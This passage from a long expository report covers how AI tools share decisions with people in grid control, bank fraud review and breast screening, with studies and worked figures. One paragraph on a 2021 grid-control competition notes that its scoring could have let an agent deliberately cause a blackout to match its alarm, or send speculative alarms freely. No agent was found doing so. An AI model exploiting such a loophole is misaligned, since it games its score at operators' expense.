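The first version of GridOptions produced its list by drawing many random sets of weights and finding the best plans under each. More draws make the list longer, but some good plans never come first under any weights, as the server example showed. Consider three invented plans:

| Plan | Changes of layout | Worst N-1 loading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120% |
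| B | 3 | 98% |
| C | 5 | 70% |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal. With a weight w on each change, the scores are 120 for A, 98 + 3w for B and 70 + 5w for C, and lower is better. Plan B beats A only if w is below about 7.3, and beats C only if w is above 14. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum always selects A or C.

Yet many operators would want B, because it prevents an overload with the fewest changes. The weighted sum does not select B because it gives equal weight to every percentage point of loading, whereas an operator cares most about getting below 100%.

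GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights. At w = 10, plans A and C both score 120 and B scores 128, so a list of the best three would include B. But in a real grid, thousands of other plans might score between 120 and 128 and push B off the list. Some learning methods have the same weakness. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) train software under different weights on a small test grid and keep only the strategies that are best under some weighting.

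A more reliable approach is to look for the plan with the lowest loading for each number of changes, which would find B as the best plan with three changes. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) does this with layouts that a trained model suggests. On historical TenneT data, the method produced a day's plans in four to seven minutes. It kept N-1 loading below 100% on all 31 test days from the same period as the training data and on more than 75% of 181 later days.

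### ToOp, the tool of 50Hertz and Elia

Operators at 50Hertz and Elia are testing ToOp, which has to work much faster than GridOptions. Westerbeck and colleagues report that finding a good layout by hand takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and that Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. Westerbeck's team limits the software to 15 minutes so that people have time to check its proposals.

ToOp also uses an evolutionary search, but it sorts the candidates into 552 compartments according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. A candidate competes only with others in its compartment, so a simple plan can stay on the list even if more complicated plans relieve more congestion. Within each compartment, ToOp ranks candidates by a weighted sum, mainly the total overload plus penalties for each overloaded line.

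The table gives the lowest total overload, in megawatts, that ToOp achieved for one congested hour on one of the two grids. With no action, the total overload would be 2,637 MW.

| Substations split | No line disconnected | One line disconnected | Two lines disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,637 | 1,416 | 918 |
| 1 | 2,171 | 1,351 | 909 |
| 2 | 2,182 | 1,417 | 905 |
| 3 | 1,730 | 1,457 | 908 |

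The lowest overload, 905 megawatts, requires two disconnections and two splits. Two disconnections alone leave 918 megawatts. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds normal forecast errors and each additional operation carries some risk. A tool that showed only the plan with the lowest overload would have hidden the simpler one.

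The fast search uses simplified physics, so ToOp checks promising candidates with a full simulation before showing them to anyone. Only 16.9% of them passed on this grid. Operators must still check stability and short-circuit currents if they think it necessary.

Another weakness is that the total overload stands in for the cost of redispatch, which the companies work out only after they have chosen a layout. *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on 50 congested situations in a standard test grid. The layout with the best overload score often made redispatch more expensive than it would have been with the layout unchanged. The search had often kept cheaper layouts too, but an operator who saw only overloads could not have identified them. On a larger test grid, none of the layouts the search kept reduced the cost.

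Scoring each layout by its estimated redispatch cost worked better, even with simplified physics. The tests show that a list can offer a wide choice and still omit the figure that matters most to the company paying for redispatch. They did not include N-1 failures or real grids, so they do not show that ToOp raises costs in Germany or Belgium.

### How operators choose

Very little evidence shows which plans operators select from such lists, or whether they choose better with a list than with a single recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues report one operator preference, which is to keep all couplers closed whenever feasible. They also found that simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, but this describes the effects of the plans, not operators' choices. The prediction that operators would prefer 918 megawatts to 905 is plausible but also untested.

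TenneT's experience suggests that too many options can burden operators. Its developers feared that a new set of plans every day would overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Slow calculations were also a problem. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the developers would update perhaps once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. This reduced the work of reviewing plans, but the plans were less closely fitted to each day's conditions.

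ToOp could create a similar burden. In the example above, 133 layouts passed the full simulation. An operator with 15 to 30 minutes to review them all would have about 7 to 14 seconds for each. The operator would need to filter the list first, for example by asking for the best layout with no splits, and the choice of filter would settle part of the trade-off.

An experiment outside the industry gives some support for short lists. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), online participants tried to contain a wildfire in a computer game and made better decisions when AI narrowed the actions open to them. But a game of at most 20 minutes is weak evidence of how trained operators behave, since they know their grid and are accountable for the result. Grid companies could gather better evidence by recording which plans were on the list, which one the operator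 chose and how the day turned out.

Few control rooms can yet supply such records. A review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that these tools are still used only in tests or for limited support in control rooms, and that their user interfaces are underdeveloped.

### An attention budget for alarms

Lists suit decisions that people can prepare the evening before. During the day, software might eventually operate the grid and alert an operator only when it predicts that it will fail. Such software would need a deferral rule that warns operators early enough to be useful but not so often that they stop paying attention.

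*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes how RTE and its research partners built this problem into a competition in 2021. About 100 participants entered software agents that ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. The agents could switch lines, rearrange substations and pay for redispatch. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. If the grid could no longer meet demand, that counted as a blackout and the week ended early.

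An agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget. The budget held at most 3 units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so replacing the unit used by one alarm took 16 hours. Unlike a reader's risk credit for classified documents, this budget refills automatically, and the software uses it on a person's behalf.

An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. A later alarm would leave no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes, a generous allowance compared with the 36 seconds that the pilots had over Überlingen. For an alarm m minutes before a blackout, the published formula is

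S = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 otherwise. If an agent sent several valid alarms, the best one counted. A week without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200.

The published results do not match this formula. An alarm 40 minutes ahead that named the wrong area should score about 54, but the results give 64. All the listed scores fit a version that squares the timing error:

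S = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²) × F

This version is more lenient towards small timing errors. The alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the grid's operating cost determined the other 70%.

The scoring has two odd consequences. First, a blackout with a perfect alarm earned the same alarm score as no blackout, so only the operating score discouraged an agent from deliberately causing a blackout to match its alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate failure and found none. Second, an unnecessary alarm lost no points directly. An agent with a full budget gained nothing by staying silent, so it could send a speculative alarm at little risk unless it needed several more within the next 16 hours. Real operators might lose trust in such an agent even if it stayed within its budget.

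### What the entrants achieved

| Place | Total score | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| 2 | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| 3 | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| 5 | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner also sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. It spent 1.5% of the time with too little budget to send an alarm, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

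The difference came partly from planning. The winning agent looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would remove an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload. In one week it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and then had no budget left for another.

Both agents sent an alarm before each of their blackouts. In six of the seven cases without a valid alarm, the last alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. A larger budget would not have helped much in those cases, because the agents could not foresee the disconnection.

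The agents were poor at locating the trouble. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, whereas random guessing among three areas would have got three right on average. An operator who trusted the location would usually have started by studying the wrong part of the grid. Some of the good timing was also luck, since in two of the weeks both agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could.

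Another experiment suggests that alarms become harder to design as agents improve. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule to an agent that never intervened and to one that used simulations to choose corrective actions. The rule produced valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised the counts to 21 and 13. The active agent solved many of the easy problems itself, so the rule wasted alarms on them, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes.

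No person received any of these alarms. The competition measured whether software could predict its own failures, not whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could prevent a blackout. It also treated every alarm as requiring the same amount of attention, although an operator may have less attention to give at the end of a night shift.

The tools that TenneT, 50Hertz and Elia have since deployed or begun to test offer lists of plans but do not limit the number of alarms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from RTE and TenneT, suggests that GridOptions could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before. RTE is also experimenting with language models that plan and run grid simulations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP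 Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes that the user approve the initial plan and be asked again whenever the study enters a new round of actions. It sets no limit on the number of requests. User studies are planned but have not yet taken place.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Besides being able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias, as described earlier, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, and to stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

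Lawmakers have postponed these duties for electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether a planning tool such as GridOptions is a safety component, since an operator has to approve and carry out every plan. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that the tool still needed a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step.

A list of plans makes it easy to reject any one of them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing the advantages and disadvantages of several options reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software, compared with a recommendation that people can only accept or reject. But operators override the tool only when they use a plan that it left out, and in 2025 GridOptions had no way for them to enter their own plan and compare it with the others. They were free to work out an alternative elsewhere, but in the experiment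 with 2,784 participants described earlier, people corrected AI less often when a correction took extra work. Operators could therefore show automation bias by assuming that the list contains every plan worth considering.

Operators can close a tool that only makes suggestions and plan by hand, so the power to stop it matters little. That power would matter much more for agents like those in the competition, which operate the grid themselves. Switching off such an agent does not return the grid to its standard layout. Before one of its blackouts, the runner-up had made a long series of changes that took the grid far from that layout. An operator who stopped the agent then would have taken over an unfamiliar and overloaded grid. A safe stop would therefore also require a tested way to return to a layout that people know how to run.

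## Bank fraud review: sharing cases between a model and a limited team

Banks use software to score payments and account applications for fraud. The software decides most cases by itself and raises alerts on others for an analyst to review. Its objectives are security assurance, which means stopping fraud, and operational continuity, which means letting honest customers pay without delay. A bank's analysts face a constant stream of alerts, unlike a grid operator, who may study a few plans for the next day. The bank therefore has to choose which alerts its analysts see.

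Missed fraud and false alarms can both be expensive. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, in 4.06 million cases. Banks must reimburse many customers who were tricked into making a payment. But checks can hurt honest customers. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand customer who wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold. The bank held the payment while it checked for a scam, and the customer complained that the exchange rate moved during the delay and made the gold more expensive. The ombudsman sided with the bank.

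*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes that an analyst takes a median of six minutes to review an alert, with enough slow cases to raise the mean to about seven. At that rate, one analyst could review about 67 alerts in eight hours without a break. The review time is an assumption because no public source exists, and banks typically disclose little about this work.

### Learning to defer

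The simplest deferral rule escalates the cases on which the model is least confident. This ignores whether a reviewer would do any better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both. One model predicts whether a case is fraudulent, and another predicts how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. If the two errors cost the same, the rule is to escalate case x when

P(best reviewer is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

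Suppose two payments look suspicious and the team can review only one. The model's confidence is 60% on the first, which looks like a scam where a criminal talked the customer into paying. Reviewers are right about such payments only 55% of the time. The model's confidence is 80% on the second, which looks like it was made by someone who took over the customer's account. Reviewers are right about those payments 95% of the time.

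The confidence rule escalates the first payment, so the expected number of errors is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. Learning to defer escalates the second, so the expected number is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. Without any review, the model would make 0.60 expected errors, so the confidence rule uses an analyst's time and makes the decisions worse.

### Ten alerts and three review places

When errors have unequal costs, the system should compare expected losses instead of error rates. In this invented example, a missed fraud costs 400 and blocking an honest payment costs 100. The model chooses the action with the lower expected loss, so it blocks a payment when the probability of fraud is above 20%. The reviewers' accuracy comes from *PixSim*, which assumes analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams, because a takeover leaves signs on the device while a scam victim authorises the payment. For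 simplicity, the reviewers here never refuse an honest payment (*PixSim* assumes they refuse 3%).

| Alert | Suspected type | Probability of fraud | Expected cost, model decides | Expected cost, reviewer decides | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scam | 50% | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| 2 | Scam | 40% | 60 | 72 | −12 |
| 3 | Takeover | 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | Takeover | 30% | 70 | 18 | 52 |
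| 5 | Scam | 25% | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| 6 | Takeover | 25% | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| 7 | Scam | 20% | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| 8 | Takeover | 15% | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| 9 | Scam | 10% | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | Takeover | 80% | 20 | 48 | −28 |

If the model decides all ten alerts, the expected cost is 580. Escalating the three alerts with probabilities closest to 50% (1, 2 and 3) raises it to 612. In alert 1, for example, the model would have blocked the payment and stopped any fraud, whereas a reviewer lets 45% of scams through. Escalating the alerts with the highest expected cost under the model (5, 6 and 7) lowers the total to 446. Escalating 4, 6 and 8 gives the lowest total, 417, but finding that combination requires an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy as well as the model's.

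The fourth-largest saving is 44, so a fourth review place would be worth 44. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule always subtracts a "shadow price" for each decision-maker's time from their expected performance and gives the case to whoever has the highest result. Here any price between 44 and 51 for a review fills exactly three places. When the queue is full, the cost of a review therefore includes the saving lost on the case it displaces, as well as the delay and the reviewer's time.

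### The method of Alves and colleagues

Much of the research on learning to defer assumes a single reviewer or unlimited review capacity. It also often requires every reviewer to have judged every training case, which would be very expensive for a bank. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method designed to remove these limitations. The method, developed by a team mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case.

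1. A classifier learns to estimate the probability of fraud from past cases.
2. A second model learns to predict whether a reviewer's decision will be correct. Its inputs are the details of the case and the reviewer's identity. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn from mistakes that reviewers have in common even when there are few decisions from each of them.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's alerts.

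In the third step, let A(i, a) be 1 if decision-maker a receives case i and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the assignment that will

maximise Σ P(a is right on case i) · A(i, a)

subject to two hard constraints. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each reviewer j receives exactly Hⱼ cases. (The published formula says "minimise", but the text makes clear that this is a slip.) Finding the perfect assignment can take very long, so the researchers stopped the solver after 60 seconds, beyond which they saw no significant improvement.

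The main alternative tested, called one-vs-all, trains a separate error model for each reviewer. It gives each case to the reviewer with the highest score until that reviewer reaches capacity, then to the reviewer with the next-highest score. An early case that several reviewers could handle may therefore fill a place that would be better used for a later case.

Alves and colleagues treat missing a fraud as worse than rejecting an honest applicant, so they give honest cases less weight in training. In their main setting, an honest case has 0.057 times the weight of a fraudulent one, which makes missing one fraud as bad as rejecting about 17.5 honest applicants. At that ratio, rejecting an applicant does less harm on average than accepting them if they have more than a 5.4% chance of being a fraudster. They derived the ratio from a detection target that researchers had set for the dataset,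 not from a bank's financial records.

This weighting gives the right answer for a single case, but not always when cases compete for a reviewer. An application with a 50% chance of fraud has an average weight of 0.53, and one with a 1% chance has an average weight of 0.066. An improvement on the first should count eight times as much, but the solver adds up the probabilities as if both applications had the same weight.

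### What the experiments found

The researchers used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. A first model raised alerts, and DeCCaF distributed them among a classifier and nine simulated reviewers. A formula set each reviewer's probability of error based on the details of the application and the first model's score.

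The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
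| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF did significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six settings. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, apparently relative to one-vs-all. In the first row, DeCCaF was no better than assigning cases at random. When wrong rejections had the lowest cost, neither method could predict which reviewers would be right, and their rankings were slightly worse than chance. DeCCaF still did clearly better in the fourth row, probably because it chose well which cases to leave to the classifier.

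These tests show that the method can distribute cases well among reviewers whose errors follow a regular pattern. They are weaker evidence of how well it works when human review is scarce, because the researchers gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts and the simulated reviewers the rest. A real bank could let the classifier decide any number of cases. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduced a related set of simulated fraud reviewers, warns that a system for real use would need data from human reviewers.

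DeCCaF also has to wait for a batch of cases, which is acceptable for account applications but not for instant payments. Wu and colleagues handle cases one at a time by adjusting the shadow price. Each reviewer's price rises when they receive a case and falls slightly when someone else does, which keeps each person's workload close to a target share. One of their tests divided distorted photographs between a neural network and a person whose labels had already been recorded. The method made fewer errors than random assignment at every split of the work they tested.

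### Real people respond to the mix of cases

Recorded labels cannot show how people react to the cases a deferral rule selects for them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested those reactions in *Too Much of the Same* by asking 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A deferral rule had escalated all the images. Some participants saw equal numbers of each kind, while for others 90% of the images were of one kind.

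People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the mix was even, but only 62% when nine out of ten were smooth. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run.

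Deferral rules can easily create such uneven mixes. In a test on chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three common methods escalated about 10% of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. Fraud is also rare, so a deferral rule could change the mix of cases analysts see and thereby change their accuracy. DeCCaF, however, assumes that a reviewer's accuracy on a case does not depend on the other cases in the queue.

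It is hard to say which way this would affect a bank. If most alerts involve honest customers, the galaxy result suggests that analysts would block too many of them. But Pesenti and colleagues also cite studies of airport screening and other visual searches in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. The galaxy participants were not experts and received no feedback, whereas fraud analysts have experience and learn how some of their cases turned out. The experiment needs to be repeated with bank staff.

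### Reviewers change over time

A model of a reviewer's errors can also go out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people in a public image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of a session than in the first.

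Their system tracks whether a reviewer's latest decisions were correct and sends fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. It did better than standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers were again simulated, although on the photographs their accuracy declined in the same way as that of real annotators. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead builds a model of fatigue into the training.

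A bank can track an analyst's recent accuracy only if it quickly learns whether the analyst's decisions were right. Fraud investigations and customer disputes can take much longer than a shift. Mou and colleagues tested delayed, noisy and missing feedback, but a bank that learns the outcome weeks later could not use it to detect tiredness the same afternoon. It might do better to limit how long analysts work without a break.

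### Errors in cases nobody reviews

Selective review also limits what the bank can learn about its model. No analyst checks the payments that the system approves automatically, though the bank may learn of a fraud later if the victim complains. An honest person whose application the system rejects never gets an account, so the bank has no account history to show that the rejection was a mistake.

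This can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of case. It then has about a 33% chance of being right on all of the first five that analysts review. If it is, a system that estimates accuracy from those five cases alone will put it at 100%, stop escalating such cases and never receive the feedback that would correct the estimate.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence. In a run of 1,000 cases, their formula would treat five correct answers out of five as an accuracy of only 17%, and 50 out of 50 as 84%. The system therefore escalates more cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. It also accounts for how each escalated case lengthens the queue and delays feedback from the cases behind it. However, the method assumes that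 reviewers are always right.

Another remedy is to review some cases at random. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest fraud scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations that this can keep a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. Choosing claims at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, appeared to solve the problem. However, in the ten-alert example, choosing the third alert to review at random from the remaining eight would reduce the expected saving from 163 to about 123.

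Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examines how much random checking a bank needs before it can safely let software approve payments. Past checks alone cannot guarantee the present error rate, because fraudsters may have changed their methods since. The bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change. Deng simulated random audits on public records of online payments, with results available after three days and a limit of 2% fraud among automatic approvals:

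| Share of cases audited at random | Share of cases that people review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Without enough audits, the system lacks the evidence to approve many payments on its own, but too many audits take up the time that automation was supposed to save. Speculative alarms used up the attention budget in the power-grid competition in a similar way.

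On one day in the data, past audits had found 85 frauds among 6,643 comparable payments, or 1.28%. Allowing for chance, the system put the true rate at no more than 1.91%, so it approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts would have reviewed the other 490 and carried out 308 random audits. According to the records, 1.48% of the automatic approvals were fraudulent.

These calculations assume that fraud does not become more common among such payments after the audits. If the bank allowed for an increase of 0.05 percentage points a day, the average share of automatic decisions would fall from 84% to 5%. Deng also treats the recorded labels as perfect audit results. If auditors missed 45% of frauds, as *PixSim* assumes for scams, the 1.28% they found would imply a true rate of about 2.3%, above the limit.

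### When the best analyst gets the hardest cases

Minimising total cost can also make a better analyst look worse than a weaker one. Suppose Ana is right on 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. With one case of each kind, giving Ana the hard one and Ben the easy one yields 1.70 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.58 the other way round. A system that always gives Ana the hard cases and Ben the easy ones will record 80% accuracy for Ana and 90% for Ben, although Ana is better at both kinds.

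Alves and colleagues warn that such figures could lead to unfair performance reviews. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly selected cases, both to compare analysts fairly and to collect data for retraining. In their experiment, past cases had been assigned at random, so the error model had a representative sample for each reviewer. Once a bank uses the system, it loses that advantage unless it keeps assigning some cases at random. Without those, Ana would no longer see any easy cases, and the bank could not tell whether she was still better at them than Ben.

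Reviewing mostly difficult cases may also be more tiring, so Ana's accuracy on them could fall below the 80% that justified assigning them to her. A bank could limit the number of difficult cases per shift as another hard constraint, though this would mean fewer correct decisions in the short run.

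## Breast screening: sending disagreements to a third reader

Breast screening programmes offer regular mammograms (breast X-rays) to women without symptoms. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram separately and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader settles the case (arbitration) or a small group of radiologists discusses it (a consensus meeting). Specialists normally read every case and escalate those they disagree on, whereas in bank fraud review a model chooses which cases people see.

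The two readers have the same goal, unlike the security and continuity scorers in the server example. The conflict is between the errors of missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman, who then goes through worry, more images and sometimes a biopsy. A reader who recalls women more readily misses fewer cancers but alarms more healthy women. Of every 1,000 women in a large German study described below, radiologists recalled about 42 and diagnosed breast cancer in about six.

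Adjudication is routine in these programmes, and researchers can measure how well it works. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer. If adjudicators wrongly clear a woman, her cancer may be found before the next screening (an interval cancer) or at that screening (a next-round cancer).

Screening programmes differ in which cases they send to arbitration and who decides them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers two London centres. One arbitrates only disagreements, and the other also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall. In Germany, consensus meetings include both original readers and a head radiologist. In Denmark, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbitrator sees both earlier decisions and may have been the second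 reader.

### AI as one of the two readers

The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and other countries have shortages too. One response is to let AI replace the second reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this idea, ScreenTrustCAD, which covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case while viewing the AI's score and markings.

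Because a single flag was enough to send a case forward, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have produced:

| Readers | Cases sent to consensus | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

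Replacing one radiologist with AI led to 868 more discussions, but also to 73 fewer recalls and 11 more cancers found. It would also save 55,581 readings, far more work than the extra discussions would add even if each took five times as long as a reading. However, the consensus radiologists knew what both colleagues had decided. In a real replacement there would be no second radiologist's opinion, so the discussions might go differently.

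### AI as an extra reader

AI can also read mammograms in addition to two radiologists and flag cases they have cleared so that another person reviews them. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe how four Hungarian sites introduced this arrangement, first in pilots and then in daily practice. In the first seven months of daily use, radiologists screened 15,953 women and found 238 cancers. The AI flagged 1,186 of the women they had cleared. One of three experienced arbitrators reviewed each flagged case, and they recalled 48 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

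That is 108 reviews for each additional cancer found. In a simulation, a stricter threshold flagged only 457 cases and still found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 729 reviews therefore found only one more cancer, which is a poor use of radiologists' time if they are scarce.

The newest studies repeat the design elsewhere. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added AI to double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. The comparison below covers cases that only the AI flagged, calculated from differences between published totals for the Swedish and German studies.

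| Study | Flagged only by AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Share recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,898 | 87 | 19 | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| Ng and colleagues | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.9 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 17.3% | 1.2 |

The German radiologists sided with the AI about four times as often as the others but found only slightly more cancers per flag. The three studies used different software and screened different populations, so the adjudicators' habits may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap is consistent with a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), which concludes that AI's effect on recalls appears to depend on the chosen threshold and the method of arbitration, not on the algorithm.

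Early detection also matters more for some cancers than for others. In Lehnen's study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were hormone-sensitive and dividing slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that GEMINI, a British evaluation that also used AI as an extra reader, found 11 additional cancers. Human arbitrators had already reviewed four of these cases and cleared the women. If AI also took over some of the routine reading, human readings would fall by 31% with one arbitrator per case, but by only 19% with three.

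### AI as a prompt to reconsider

A third design leaves the decision with the original reader. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists first judged each mammogram without any marks from the AI. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the case highly suspicious, the software highlighted the suspicious area and prompted them to accept its suggestion or reject it, which is an override.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 260,739 women had their mammograms read by at least one radiologist using AI software, and a comparison group of 201,079 women had radiologists who did not use it. The software prompted radiologists 2,233 times, and they accepted 1,077 of the prompts (48%). The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. According to the paper, these cancers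 would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist may have spotted some of them independently.

About nine cancers were found per 100 prompts, compared with about one per 100 flags in the extra-reader studies. A major reason is that the prompt had a much stricter threshold, so it appeared for fewer than 1% of women. There may be more cancers among the 1,156 rejected prompts, but finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

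After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those working without it (6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000 women) and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred to use it for mammograms it had already labelled normal. Of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were non-invasive growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

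The strongest evidence on outcomes after AI-supported screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The final results, published in January 2026, show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. These figures describe the whole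 procedure and do not count the correct flags that radiologists dismissed.

### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Warren and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Google, studied arbitration itself. They used old mammograms of 45,602 women from the two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers, while a Google system replaced the second reader in the AI arm. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules, without affecting anyone's care.

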